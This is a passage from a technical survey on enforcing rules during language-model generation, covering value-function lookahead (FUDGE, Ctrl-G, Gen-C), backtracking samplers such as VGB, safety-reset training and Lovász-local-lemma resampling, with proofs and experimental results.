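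$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}, \qquad C_{\text{act}} = \max_{u,\,a} \frac{p^*(a \mid u)}{p(a \mid u)}.$$

For rules that an output either meets or breaks, the first ratio, $C_{\text{seq}}$, is $1/Z$, because the target raises the probability of every valid output by that factor. The second, $C_{\text{act}}$, is the largest value of $V(ua)/V(u)$, which is the largest factor by which any one choice can raise the chance of success. Rejecting whole outputs needs a number of drafts proportional to $C_{\text{seq}}$. If the values of $V$ are exact, a sampler can instead accept or reject one choice at a time, and the number of draws is proportional to $C_{\text{act}}$ times the number of choices, up to logarithmic factors.

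In the running task, each choice is a block. A block that breaks its rule reduces the value to zero, and one that meets its rule raises the value by a factor of 1/0.9 or 1/0.5. The sampler accepts every block that passes, so the block counts from earlier sections are each 20 times the matching coverage:

| | Mild case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level coverage | 8.2 | 1,048,576 |
| Blocks drawn, rejecting whole outputs | 164 | 21 million |
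| Action-level coverage | 1.11 | 2 |
| Blocks drawn, using exact values | 22 | 40 |

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that the dependence on $C_{\text{seq}}$ is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that can only draw complete outputs and score them. Redrawing is wasteful, but no method is generally better without information about prefixes.

Action-level coverage can be large. If a required word must come next and the model would write it once in 10,000 tries, the coverage is 10,000. A program can avoid sampling that many times by computing the value after each possible next token, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that takes 100,000 predictions per step.

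### Learning to predict from finished outputs

One way to approximate the value function is to train a predictor on the base model's own outputs:

1. Draw many complete outputs from the base model.
2. Check each one and label it 1 if it meets the rule and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Cut the outputs into prefixes, and give each prefix the label of the finished output it came from.
4. Train a network to predict the label from the prefix.

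For a given prefix, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average label, which is the share of continuations that succeed. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the predictor approaches the value function.

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trained predictors on prefixes in this way and multiplied their outputs by the language model's token probabilities. To save computation, it evaluated only the 200 most probable tokens at each step. In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose second line had exactly ten syllables. After seven syllables it could have written the rhyming word "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" became the tenth syllable. A checker that only detected existing violations would not have favored "pretty".

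A ready-made classifier won't work as the predictor. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which considers FUDGE for controlling the difficulty of a conversation, explains that classifying a text is very different from predicting what an unfinished text will become. Later methods have kept the basic approach. Rohatgi and colleagues list Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding (2024) among the methods that fit a value function to sampled continuations. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes methods that combine the value network left over from reinforcement learning with tree search.

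The predictor can be tiny. Rohatgi and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of eight units to guide a language model writing test cases for Python functions. The network took as input the average of the language model's internal activations over the text so far, and they trained it on data from 50,000 answers.

Learned predictors can't guarantee compliance, because they can rate a prefix as likely to satisfy every rule when no continuation of it can. Each new kind of rule also requires new training data.

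### Computing the prediction on a simpler model

The other approach replaces the language model, for lookahead only, with a simpler model for which the sum over continuations is feasible to compute. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) does this with a hidden Markov model in a system called Ctrl-G. A hidden Markov model is always in one of $h$ hidden states. At each step it moves to a new state at random and emits a token, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

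Ctrl-G first trains the hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model. It then turns the rules into an automaton. The future now depends on only two things, the hidden state $z$ and the automaton state $s$, so a program can fill in a table of success probabilities by working backward from the last token. Let $w_t(z,s)$ be the probability that the automaton accepts the finished text, given these states after $t$ tokens. At the end, $w$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Before that,

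$$w_t(z,s) = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid z) \sum_{x} P(x \mid z')\, w_{t+1}(z', s'),$$

where $s'$ is the automaton state that token $x$ leads to from $s$. During generation, Ctrl-G averages the table entries over the hidden states that fit the text so far. It multiplies the resulting success probability for each candidate token by the language model's own probability for that token.

The computation for a text of $n$ tokens grows as $n m h^2$, where $m$ is the number of edges in the automaton and $h$ is the number of hidden states in the Markov model. In the larger experiments $h$ was 32,768, and the hidden Markov model had about 2 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the language model. The hidden Markov model was trained on 5 million samples and doesn't need retraining when the rules change.

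The outputs always meet the rules, because a token with no valid continuation gets probability zero. The better the hidden Markov model approximates the language model, the more closely the outputs follow the target distribution. Even a rough approximation can prevent the worst effects of masking. When a sentence had to end with "in the park", a masking program attached the phrase to unrelated text, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

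On a benchmark that asks for a sentence containing three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G included all of them every time. FUDGE did so 47% of the time, even though its language model had extra training on the task. Another test asked for story text that included two required phrases and stayed within a word limit. When continuing a passage, Ctrl-G met these rules every time, compared with 59% for GPT-4 and 1% for the same 7-billion-parameter model without Ctrl-G. Human raters scored GPT-4's continuations higher for quality, at 4.26 out of 5 against 3.96 for Ctrl-G. When the new text had to fit between two existing passages, they rated Ctrl-G higher, at 3.59 against 3.10. Ctrl-G drew 128 candidates for each answer and kept the one the language model found most probable, so these scores took more computation than a single draft would.

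Later work extends the method in several directions:

- Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, address a failure of ordinary masking, in which a model opens one JSON bracket after another and runs out of tokens before closing them. Their yes-or-no version blocks any token that leaves too little room for a valid ending. Their probabilistic version adds a hidden Markov model and serves as a proposal for particle methods.
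- *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses the language model's internal summary of the prefix to set the probabilities of the hidden states. The lookahead then reflects more of the context without extra runs of the language model.
- *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) replaces the automaton with a classifier for qualities of meaning. The classifier must have a simple structure, because with an arbitrary neural network, such as a typical judge, the program would again have to generate every continuation.

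A trained imitation isn't always necessary. *Meta-Ctrl*, which generates action plans, compared one with a uniform stand-in, and the results differed by only a few points in either direction. Lookahead added no measurable time per token (20.6 milliseconds with it, 20.9 without), though building the automata took a few seconds per task.

Ahmed and colleagues' method, Gen-C, builds a new approximation around each draft. The language model first writes a complete draft, which may break the rules. For every position, Gen-C computes how probable each token would be if the rest of the draft stayed the same. It then treats the positions as independent, so it can condition exactly on the rules and draw a valid output close to the draft. Finally, it weights several such outputs to correct for the approximation and picks one at random according to the weights. The output is always valid, and its distribution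 approaches the target as the number of weighted outputs grows. The main drawback is the computation needed to score every text that differs from the draft by one token.

In one test, the only rule was a list of banned words. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, Llama 3 8B produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of prompts. Masking the banned words reduced this to 32.4%, and Gen-C reduced it to 28.0%, with equally fluent output. Gen-C probably did better because masking acts only when a banned word is about to appear, and by then the sentence may already be hostile. Gen-C's perfect score on Sudoku is less informative, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution and any method that enforces the rules must find it.

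### Combining predictions for many rules

With $k$ rules, a developer can train one predictor per rule and multiply the results. Yang and Klein do this by adding the logarithms of the probabilities. *TreeCoder* points out that multiplication lets any single check rule out a token by giving it zero.

The product equals the true value if the rules are conditionally independent given the prefix, as they are in the running task. Without conditional independence, the product can be badly wrong even if every predictor is perfect.

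Suppose an answer must be under 100 words and cover six topics, and the model opens with an essay-style sentence half the time and a list the other half. After the essay opening, half the answers are short enough and the other half cover all the topics, but none meet both requirements. After the list opening, half the answers meet both requirements and half meet neither.

| Opening | Chance of being short | Chance of covering all topics | Product | True joint chance |
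|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| List | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The product is the same for both openings, so the sampler still chooses the essay half the time and can't produce a valid answer from there. In the target distribution, every answer opens with a list. (The product can still give the right token probabilities without independence, if it is wrong by the same factor for every candidate token.)

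A single joint predictor, trained on whether an output meets all the rules, avoids this problem but may have almost no successes to learn from. In the hard case of the running task, about 5 million of 10 million drafts meet each rule, but only about 10 meet all 20. A network that always predicts failure would have an average squared error of about one in a million, yet be useless for guiding generation. In a related result, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that several natural bounds on average error, including one measured on the base model's own outputs, are too weak for any efficient sampler to succeed in general.

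The couplet test in *FUDGE* shows the advantage of separate predictors. The second line had to follow a meter, rhyme with the first line and end a sentence. Yang and Klein trained one predictor for each requirement on 10 million GPT-2 samples that contained "essentially zero" correct couplets. Combining the three predictors raised the success rate from 0 to 44%. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for all three requirements at once reached 21%. The three requirements are probably close to independent, so separate predictors are likely to help less when rules conflict.

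The chain rule gives an exact alternative, in which each predictor estimates the probability that the output will meet its rule, given that it meets every earlier rule in the list. But there is again too little training data, because the last predictor can learn only from outputs that meet the first 19 rules, and in the hard case only about 19 of 10 million drafts do.

A reasonable compromise is to group the rules that affect one another, train one predictor per group to estimate the probability that all of its rules will be satisfied, and multiply these probabilities across groups. If each group has four rules with pass rates of 0.5, about 625,000 of 10 million drafts would pass all four rules in a given group, even if the rules were independent.

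Ctrl-G avoids the choice between separate and joint training. It merges the automata for all the rules and computes the joint probability directly, without assuming independence or needing examples of success. However, the time per token grows in proportion to the size of the merged automaton. One of the speed tests by Zhang and colleagues used an automaton with about 900 edges. Requiring 20 words can take about a million states, and the lookahead would then take more than a thousand times as long.

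Multiplying the estimates of separate predictors also multiplies their errors. If 20 predictors each overestimate by 5% the chance that a token will lead to an output that satisfies their rule, the product is too high by a factor of $1.05^{20} \approx 2.7$. An error that affects all candidate tokens equally disappears when the program rescales the probabilities, but one that favors some tokens over others distorts the output.

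### How small errors grow with length

Errors build up along the text as well. Rohatgi and colleagues use a model that writes $n$ letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, under a rule that forbids c. In the target distribution, a and b are equally likely at every position. Now suppose the learned value function is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is an a. The sampler still never writes a c, but at each position it writes an a with probability

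$$\frac{1.1}{1.1 + 1} \approx 0.524$$

instead of 0.5. Nobody would notice this in one letter. To see the effect on the whole text, count the a's. Under either distribution, all valid texts with the same number of a's are equally likely, so the total variation distance between the texts equals the distance between the two counts.

The average counts differ by about $0.0238\,n$, and each count has a standard deviation of about $0.5\sqrt{n}$, so the averages are $0.0476\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. For two bell curves of equal width, the total variation distance is $2\Phi(g/2) - 1$, where $g$ is that separation and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

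| Length | Separation in standard deviations | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 4.76 | 0.98 |

For small errors, the distance grows with the square root of the length, so a text 100 times as long needs a value function 10 times as accurate to keep the distance the same. At 10,000 letters, the sampler's distribution and the target's barely overlap. Texts with no more a's than b's make up at least half of the target's texts, but the sampler produces them at least 85,000 times less often than it should. Every output is still valid, so the sampler would get a perfect score on a test that measures only compliance.

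This growth depends on the errors being inconsistent with one another. An exact value function always equals the average of its values one token later, but the faulty one in this example doesn't. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any approximate value function with this property is the exact value function for a slightly different goal, and that its errors don't build up with length. If the values are within 10% of the exact ones everywhere, the total variation distance stays below about 0.44 for a text of any length, apart from sampling errors. A developer can enforce the property by training a second language model and defining the values from the ratio of its token probabilities to the base model's, though such values may be harder to learn. Ctrl-G's predictions have the property with respect to the hidden Markov model but generally not the language model, so the guarantee doesn't cover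 Ctrl-G.

A value function can also fail by lagging behind the output. In another example from the same paper, a model writes binary digits with equal probability, and the goal is a graded preference for 1s, so that the target writes a 1 about 73% of the time. The approximate value function gives each prefix the exact value of the prefix one digit shorter. Both candidates for the next digit get the same value, so the guidance has no effect and the sampler reproduces the base model. The KL divergence from the target grows by about 0.12 per digit.

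With strict rules, a delay in prediction can make the number of attempts needed grow exponentially again. Suppose that in the hard case a predictor detects a broken block only after the next block has begun. The sampler then accepts every block, and the chance that all 20 meet their rules is again one in 1,048,576. The prediction is correct, but a sampler that can only add text cannot remove the broken block.

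## Backtracking when a partial output goes wrong

A sampler that only adds text cannot repair a mistake that its predictor detects late. Backtracking lets the sampler delete recent text and write it again.

### Erase and retry

Botta and colleagues tested a simple version with two settings, the number of tokens to delete, $B$, and the number of repairs allowed, $Q$:

1. The model draws a token and adds it to the prefix.
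2. If any repairs remain, a learned process verifier reads the prefix. If it accepts, generation continues.
3. If it rejects, the program deletes the last $B$ tokens and writes $B$ new ones, choosing the model's most probable token each time.
4. Each repair uses up one of the $Q$. After the last one, the model finishes the text without further checks.

Deleting several tokens helps because the token that caused the problem may come before the one that revealed it. Step 3 rewrites greedily because the model made more mistakes after unusual text, and choosing the most probable tokens should return it to more typical text.

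The first experiment used strings of 32 balanced brackets. A small language model was trained on strings in which about a fifth of the brackets were square, then had to complete prefixes in which most were square. The verifier was a single linear layer, trained on 792 strings, that took the language model's internal activations as input. At points where the model had gone wrong before, ordinary sampling completed 33% of strings correctly. One repair of two tokens raised this to 42%, and four repairs of six tokens raised it to 92%.

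On 10,000 new openings, four repairs of four tokens cut the number of errors from 462 to 200. When the sampler already excluded the least likely tokens, a common setting, errors fell from 240 to 179. The improvement in that setting seems to come mostly from the greedy rewriting, because random redraws left 246 errors, no better than without backtracking. Variety hardly changed, as ten completions of the same opening contained about 5.5 different strings with backtracking and between 5.5 and 5.8 without it.

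In the second experiment, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code, had to produce test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. The score was the share of 800 requested test cases that were correct and different from one another.

| Method | Correct and distinct | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, best settings | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Best of 2 candidates per line | 68.4% | 39,364 |
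| Best of 8 candidates per line | 55.9% | 122,933 |
| Erase and retry, $Q = 4$, $B = 4$ | 71.4% | 39,443 |

Backtracking scored 5.4 points higher than ordinary sampling and used only 3% more tokens, but the gain is not conclusive because the standard error of the ordinary-sampling score alone was 4.2 points. The evidence is better for functions with misleading names, such as a list function called "add", where the score rose from 60.6% to 71.0%. A perfect verifier added little, reaching 71.9% on the main test. Deleting ten tokens at a time lowered the score to 62.2%, perhaps because rewriting more text gave the model more chances to make new mistakes.

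Erase and retry does not sample faithfully from the target distribution. Suppose a model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40%, and its second token breaks the rule 40% of the time in either case. In the target distribution, 60% of outputs start with "a". If the program responds to every failure by deleting both tokens and picking the most probable ones, every retry starts with "a". Outputs starting with "a" then make up 76% of the total, of which 36% pass on the first try and 40% are retries.

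Random redraws would remove only part of the distortion. For example, if three binary digits must include a 0, the verifier rejects only 111. Deleting one digit and redrawing until the output passes gives the same result as masking, with a total variation distance of 0.107 from the target. Deleting two digits reduces the distance to 0.071. Deleting all three is whole-output rejection sampling, which is exact but no longer saves computation by reusing part of the output.

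### VGB: a random walk over prefixes

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), replaces the fixed settings with probabilities. It treats all possible prefixes as a tree. The root is the empty prefix, each prefix branches into its one-token extensions, and the leaves are the complete outputs of $n$ tokens. Forward sampling only moves down the tree from the root to a leaf, while VGB can also move back up.

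Let $\hat V(u)$ be a learned estimate of the value of prefix $u$. Starting from the root, VGB repeats the following step:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix $u$.
2. Otherwise, give each extension $ua$ the weight $p(a \mid u)\,\hat V(ua)$, and give the parent of $u$, which is $u$ without its last token, the weight $\hat V(u)$.
3. Move to one of these neighbors with probability proportional to its weight.

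The walk can only go down from the root and can only go up from a leaf. After a set number of steps, the program returns the current prefix if it is complete and otherwise runs the walk again.

Extensions have the same weights as in forward sampling, so the only real change is the option to delete a token. Without the pauses in item 1 (the "lazy" step), the walk's distribution would never converge, because every move changes the length of the text by one and the length would keep alternating between even and odd.

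A tree with two binary digits shows the effect. The base model writes 0 and 1 with equal probability, and the string must contain at least one 0, so the target gives 00, 01 and 10 probability 1/3 each. Suppose the predictor is poor and gives both one-digit prefixes a value of 1, although the true value after a 1 is only 1/2. The final check is exact. When the walk moves, its probabilities are:

| Current prefix | Delete the last digit | Add a 0 | Add a 1 |
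|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 00, 01 or 10 | 1 | – | – |

A run might add a 1, pause, delete it, add a 0, and then add a 1 to reach 01. A forward sampler with the same faulty values would write 10 half the time. VGB deletes the prefix 1 more often than the prefix 0 because only one extension of 1 is valid, and this exactly offsets the predictor's mistake. In the long run, the walk spends 1/14 of its time at each of the three valid strings.

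### Why wrong intermediate values do no lasting harm

The general proof needs only a few lines. Write $p(u)$ for the probability that a base-model output starts with $u$, and give the link between $u$ and its extension $ua$ the weight

$$w(u, ua) = p(ua)\,\hat V(ua).$$

Multiplying all the move weights at $u$ by $p(u)$ doesn't change their proportions, and it turns them into the weights of the links that meet at $u$. So VGB always picks a link with probability proportional to its weight. Let $W(u)$ be the sum of the link weights at $u$, and suppose the walk is at each prefix with probability proportional to $W$. The chance that it is at $u$ and crosses to $ua$ in the next step is then proportional to

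$$W(u) \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{w(u,ua)}{W(u)} = \frac{w(u,ua)}{2}.$$

The chance of crossing in the other direction is the same, so the flow across every link is equal in both directions. This condition, called detailed balance, leaves the distribution unchanged.

A complete output $y$ has only one link, to its parent, so $W(y) = p(y)\,\hat V(y)$. If the final check is exact, $W(y)$ is $p(y)$ when $y$ is valid and 0 otherwise. Valid outputs therefore appear in the target proportions whatever positive values the predictor gives to unfinished prefixes. Those values affect only how long the walk takes to converge and how much time it spends on unfinished text.

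In 1989, Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum used such a walk to draw random solutions to problems like satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false settings that make a logical formula true. Their walk is the special case in which all strings are equally likely and each is either valid or invalid. The value of a prefix then depends only on how many solutions begin with it, and they showed that rough counts are enough for accurate sampling.

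### How long the walk takes

When the values are exact, the weights of the extensions add up to $V(u)$, which is also the weight of the parent. The walk is then equally likely to lengthen or shorten the text, so it needs about $n^2$ moves to travel $n$ levels. The links at each level have a total weight of $Z$, and each link counts toward two prefixes, so complete outputs hold $1/(2n)$ of the total weight across all prefixes.

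The main theorem of Rohatgi and colleagues shows that moderate errors don't change this picture much. Suppose every estimate is within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the true value and the final check is exact. Up to logarithmic factors in the length, VGB needs

$$n^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4 \log(1/\delta)$$

steps to settle. It is then at a complete output with probability at least $1/(8(1+\varepsilon)n)$, and the complete outputs are within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the target. Since most runs end on unfinished text, the program needs on the order of $n$ runs, which brings the total to about $n^3$ steps. By contrast, the errors of a forward sampler grow with length, and extra computation on the same draft does not remove them.

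Making the walk stay longer at complete outputs reduces the total number of steps to about $n^2$, which may be the limit for algorithms of this kind. When the estimates are very accurate, momentum can reduce it further by making the walk less likely to reverse direction. Each step also takes more computation than generating a token normally, because the program has to estimate the value of every possible extension or of a sample of them.

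In the hard case of the running task, suppose each value is one block out of date and only the final check is exact. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the predictor gives positive values to some prefixes that have no valid completion, but we can calculate the average directly. Not counting pauses, the walk takes about 780 moves on average to reach its first valid answer, while whole-output rejection needs about a million drafts. With exact values, the walk would take 400 moves but a forward sampler would finish after accepting 20 blocks, so backtracking is worth the extra moves only when the predictions are unreliable.

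### The final check

The balance argument requires $\hat V(y)$ to be correct for complete outputs. This is easy to ensure for rules that code can check. When a judge checks the rules instead, the outputs are faithful to the judge's verdicts, but not necessarily to the rules themselves.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that needs no exact final check and allows some estimates to be far off. It assumes that, for outputs drawn from the target, the ratio of estimated to true value averages at most $1+\varepsilon$ at every position, and so does its inverse. After about $n^5(1+\varepsilon)^6/\delta^4$ steps, all but a share $\delta$ of the target's outputs have a probability under VGB of at least

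$$\frac{\delta}{48\,n\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times their target probability. So VGB rarely loses any typical valid output completely, though it may produce some much less often than it should. For $n = 100$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, the bound allows outputs to be about 58,000 times too rare. That is a loose guarantee, but the factor grows only in proportion to length, whereas the distortion of a forward sampler can grow exponentially.

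### What the experiments measured

Unlike the theoretical algorithm, the implementation stops as soon as the walk reaches a complete output. This saves time but can bias the result, as Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-digit example, the first complete output is 10 with probability 0.4, which is closer to the target of 1/3 than the forward sampler's 1/2. The bias disappears if the values are exact.

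The first test used value functions trained for the earlier task that forbids the letter c. For texts of 5 to 10 letters, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the target than forward sampling with the same values, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when the predictor had plenty of training data, and much faster when it had little.

A second artificial task was designed to delay evidence of a mistake. In every group of four or five digits, the last digit showed whether the sum of the earlier ones was even or odd, and the rule depended on that last digit. Neural networks find such sums hard to learn, so for much of training the predictor detected a mistake one digit too late. During that period, VGB found valid outputs in less running time than forward sampling, and its advantage grew for longer strings.

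In the bracket task, the base model was trained mostly on square brackets and had to complete a prefix of 16 round brackets. The table covers 3,000 completions per method, without an exact final check. A step is one token drawn or one move of the walk.

| Method | Correct | Distinct correct strings | Steps per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward sampling with learned values | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
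| Best of 8 candidates per token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Picking the best candidate at each token gave the highest accuracy but kept producing the same few strings. VGB was almost as accurate, and its strings were far more varied. Its step count is less impressive when compared with redrawing whole strings until one is correct, which would take about 17/0.028 ≈ 607 steps per correct string and would exactly match the model's own distribution over correct strings.

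The same comparison holds when the final check is exact. Across 12 openings, VGB averaged 416 steps per valid string, compared with 604 for redrawing. VGB's average error in the placement of opening brackets was 0.25, compared with 0.39 for forward sampling. Redrawing has no such error and doesn't require training a value function on 10,000 completions. VGB's advantage in steps should increase on longer outputs, where the number of steps needed for redrawing can grow exponentially. Momentum reduced the number of steps, but its distributional error was about as large as that of forward sampling.

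The evidence from ordinary language models is thinner. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, wrote test cases for the same kind of list function as CodeLlama did. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 70 with VGB and 92 with forward sampling, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object in the lists or in the share of distinct outputs. Backtracking improved accuracy only when the value function used the model's activations averaged over the text, rather than those for the latest token alone.

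The last test needed no trained predictor. The same model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it did unprompted by any enforcement in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. VGB used a crude estimate, $\hat V(u) = \alpha^{m}$ for a prefix with no "e" and $m$ tokens still to write, and 0 for any other prefix. With a local pass rate of $s$, the probability that a move deletes a token is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + s}.$$

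The walk therefore backs out of text that the model can continue only by breaking the rule. In the earlier example that ended in "mortg", with a local pass rate of 0.001 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the walk would delete a token in 99.7% of moves. Masking must continue from such dead ends, and in this test it produced a sentence about buying "two hamburgars". For a wide range of $\alpha$, a GPT-4o-mini judge rated VGB's sentences more coherent than masking's, and a larger Qwen model assigned them higher probability.

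### Later work on backtracking

Several papers from 2026 build on VGB. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) look for the fastest way to reach one good output, without trying to match a distribution. They prove that the best strategy never has to undo more than the latest step. It keeps the best prefix so far, extends it repeatedly, and discards every extension that doesn't reduce the expected number of remaining steps. This requires an accurate estimate of that number, which a late predictor doesn't provide. Their results allow for independent random errors, but no efficient algorithm works if small errors fall in the worst places.

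On a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, a practical version solved 81% of cases with about 15,300 tokens per case. Tree of Thoughts, a search method that develops several partial solutions side by side, solved 74% with about 19,200 tokens per case.

VGB can delete only from the end of a text, so repairing an early sentence means losing everything after it. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) removes this limitation for models that fill in blanks in any order. Its walk can blank out a token anywhere, and it still converges quickly when the value estimates are substantially wrong. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) adapts the approach to continuous outputs such as images. Under its assumptions, the method preserves the exact target distribution, but verifier errors can slow the walk, and on small budgets the computation needed for evaluation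 can cancel the gains. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) connects VGB to particle methods, which can run largely in parallel.

### Models trained to take text back

Another line of work trains the language model to flag its own bad passages. This changes the model's parameters, so it isn't purely inference-time enforcement, but the correction happens during generation. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to emit a reset token after starting an unsafe answer. The software then hides everything before the token from the user, but the failed attempt stays in the model's context while it writes a new answer.

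The models were trained first on examples of unsafe openings followed by a reset and a safe reply, then on pairs of better and worse responses. On 1,033 prompts designed to elicit unsafe text, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. The Llama model reset on about half of these prompts, so many resets must have been false alarms. Resets delayed the first visible text by about a second on average and reduced throughput by 12%. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

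Resetting a long answer is wasteful when only one sentence is wrong. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) instead has the model label the violation and rewrite the harmful passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) shortens this to a label and the number of tokens to remove. Software deletes those tokens from the visible text, and a small buffer can keep users from seeing them. Reinforcement learning rewards safe answers and successful repairs, and penalizes missed violations and unnecessary deletions.

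In one test, attackers planted harmful text in the middle of an answer. The attack succeeded 68–81% of the time against five ordinary Gemma and Llama models, and 3–7% of the time against the versions trained to backtrack. With supervised training alone, it succeeded 3–6% of the time, so reinforcement learning added no measurable protection on this test.

None of these training objectives is designed to match the target distribution. Any violation the model does not detect also stays in the answer. Adding a rule may require new training examples, whereas VGB can enforce a new rule without retraining the language model, as long as it has some estimate of value and a reliable final check.

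## Redrawing only the parts that break a rule

Backtracking to an early mistake throws away all the text after it. If each rule depends on only a few parts of the output, a program can instead redraw those parts and keep the rest. Probability theory explains when this is fast and when it is faithful, but only if the parts are independent. Because the parts of a text depend on one another, practical methods for language models use the idea without its guarantees.

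### The Lovász local lemma

Suppose an output consists of independent random parts and each rule depends on only some of them. Two rules overlap if they depend on a common part. Suppose also that each rule is broken with probability at most $p$ and overlaps with at most $d$ others. The Lovász local lemma, which Erdős and Lovász introduced in the 1970s, guarantees that at least one output satisfies every rule if $4pd \le 1$. This condition doesn't involve the total number of rules, so a developer can keep adding rules as long as the inequality still holds.

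Sason (2026), in *The Lovász Local Lemma*, gives a sharper version with an explicit bound. For $d \ge 1$, the condition above implies

$$Z \ge \left(\frac{d}{d+1}\right)^k.$$

The proof uses the chain rule to write the probability that an output meets every rule as a product with one factor per rule. The next rule fails with probability at most $1/(d+1)$, no matter how many of the other rules the output already meets, so each factor is at least $d/(d+1)$.

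Suppose an answer has 21 blocks and 20 rules, and each rule depends on two neighboring blocks and fails with probability 1/8. Each rule overlaps with at most two others, so $4pd = 1$ and $Z$ is at least $(2/3)^{20}$, or about one in 3,300. Adding up the failure rates would guarantee nothing, because they sum to 2.5, which is more than 1. With 200 such rules, the guaranteed $Z$ falls to about one in $10^{35}$. No general bound could avoid this exponential decline, since $Z = (1-p)^k$ even when the rules are independent. The lemma therefore proves that valid outputs exist, but redrawing whole outputs might never find one.

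### The Moser–Tardos algorithm

Moser and Tardos (2009), in *A constructive proof of the general Lovász Local Lemma*, showed that a very simple procedure finds a valid output quickly:

1. Draw every part at random.
2. If the output breaks any rules, pick one of them.
3. Redraw all the parts that this rule reads, and keep the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output meets every rule.

If $4pd \le 1$, their bound on the expected number of redraws is $k/d$. In the example with 21 blocks, that is at most 10 redraws of two blocks each on average, or 41 blocks including the first draft. Redrawing whole answers could take as many as 70,000 blocks.

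A redraw can satisfy one rule but break neighboring ones, so it isn't obvious that the process ends. The proof traces each redraw back to the earlier redraws that could have led to it, forming a tree. Every rule in the tree must have failed on freshly drawn parts, so any particular tree of $s$ redraws occurs with probability at most $p^s$. The number of possible trees grows with $s$, but under the lemma's condition it grows too slowly to offset this shrinking probability, so long chains of repairs are unlikely.

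The bound holds whichever broken rule the program picks. The program can also repair several broken rules at once if they don't overlap. With slightly stricter limits on the failure rates, the number of parallel rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

### Why the output can be biased

Suppose an answer has three sentences, each of which independently mentions the price with probability 1/2. One rule is that sentences 1 and 2 must not both mention it, and the other is that sentences 2 and 3 must not both mention it. If we write 1 for a sentence that mentions the price and 0 for one that doesn't, the valid patterns are 000, 100, 010, 001 and 101. Each has probability 1/5 under the target distribution.

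If Moser–Tardos always repairs the first pair before the second, it produces 000, 010 and 001 with probability 2/9 each, and 100 and 101 with probability 1/6 each. The total variation distance from the target is 1/15, or about 0.07. The bias comes from the sentences the program keeps. When the first draft is 011, the program redraws the last two sentences and keeps the first, which doesn't mention the price. If the first sentence had mentioned the price, the draft would have been 111, and the program would have redrawn that sentence. The program is therefore less likely to keep a first sentence that mentions the price.

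According to *New Constructive Aspects of the Lovász Local Lemma* (2010), the output distribution approximates the target well under the lemma's conditions. But Guo, Jerrum and Liu (2016), in *Uniform Sampling through the Lovász Local Lemma*, point out that such results are too weak to guarantee a small total variation distance. Finding a valid output is easy when $p$ is below roughly $1/(ed)$, where $e \approx 2.718$, but they cite a result that even approximate sampling is NP-hard in general once $pd^2$ exceeds a certain constant. For some sets of rules, then, a program can quickly find a valid output but can't efficiently sample valid outputs in the right proportions, unless P = NP.

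### Partial rejection sampling

Guo and colleagues show that Moser–Tardos is exactly faithful if no two overlapping rules can fail at the same time. They call the resulting method partial rejection sampling.

We can treat each part as having a list, fixed before the program starts, of the values it will take, with each redraw moving to the next value. If we replace the final values of a finished run with those of another valid output and run the program again, then under the condition it makes exactly the same redraws and ends at the new output. The condition is therefore enough to keep the valid outputs in their original proportions, whatever the history of redraws. The price example fails this test because changing the first sentence from 0 to 1 can change which pair the program repairs first.

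Jerrum (2024), in *Fundamentals of partial rejection sampling*, gives an exact formula for the cost when the condition holds:

$$\text{expected redraws} = \frac{P(\text{exactly one rule fails})}{P(\text{no rule fails})},$$

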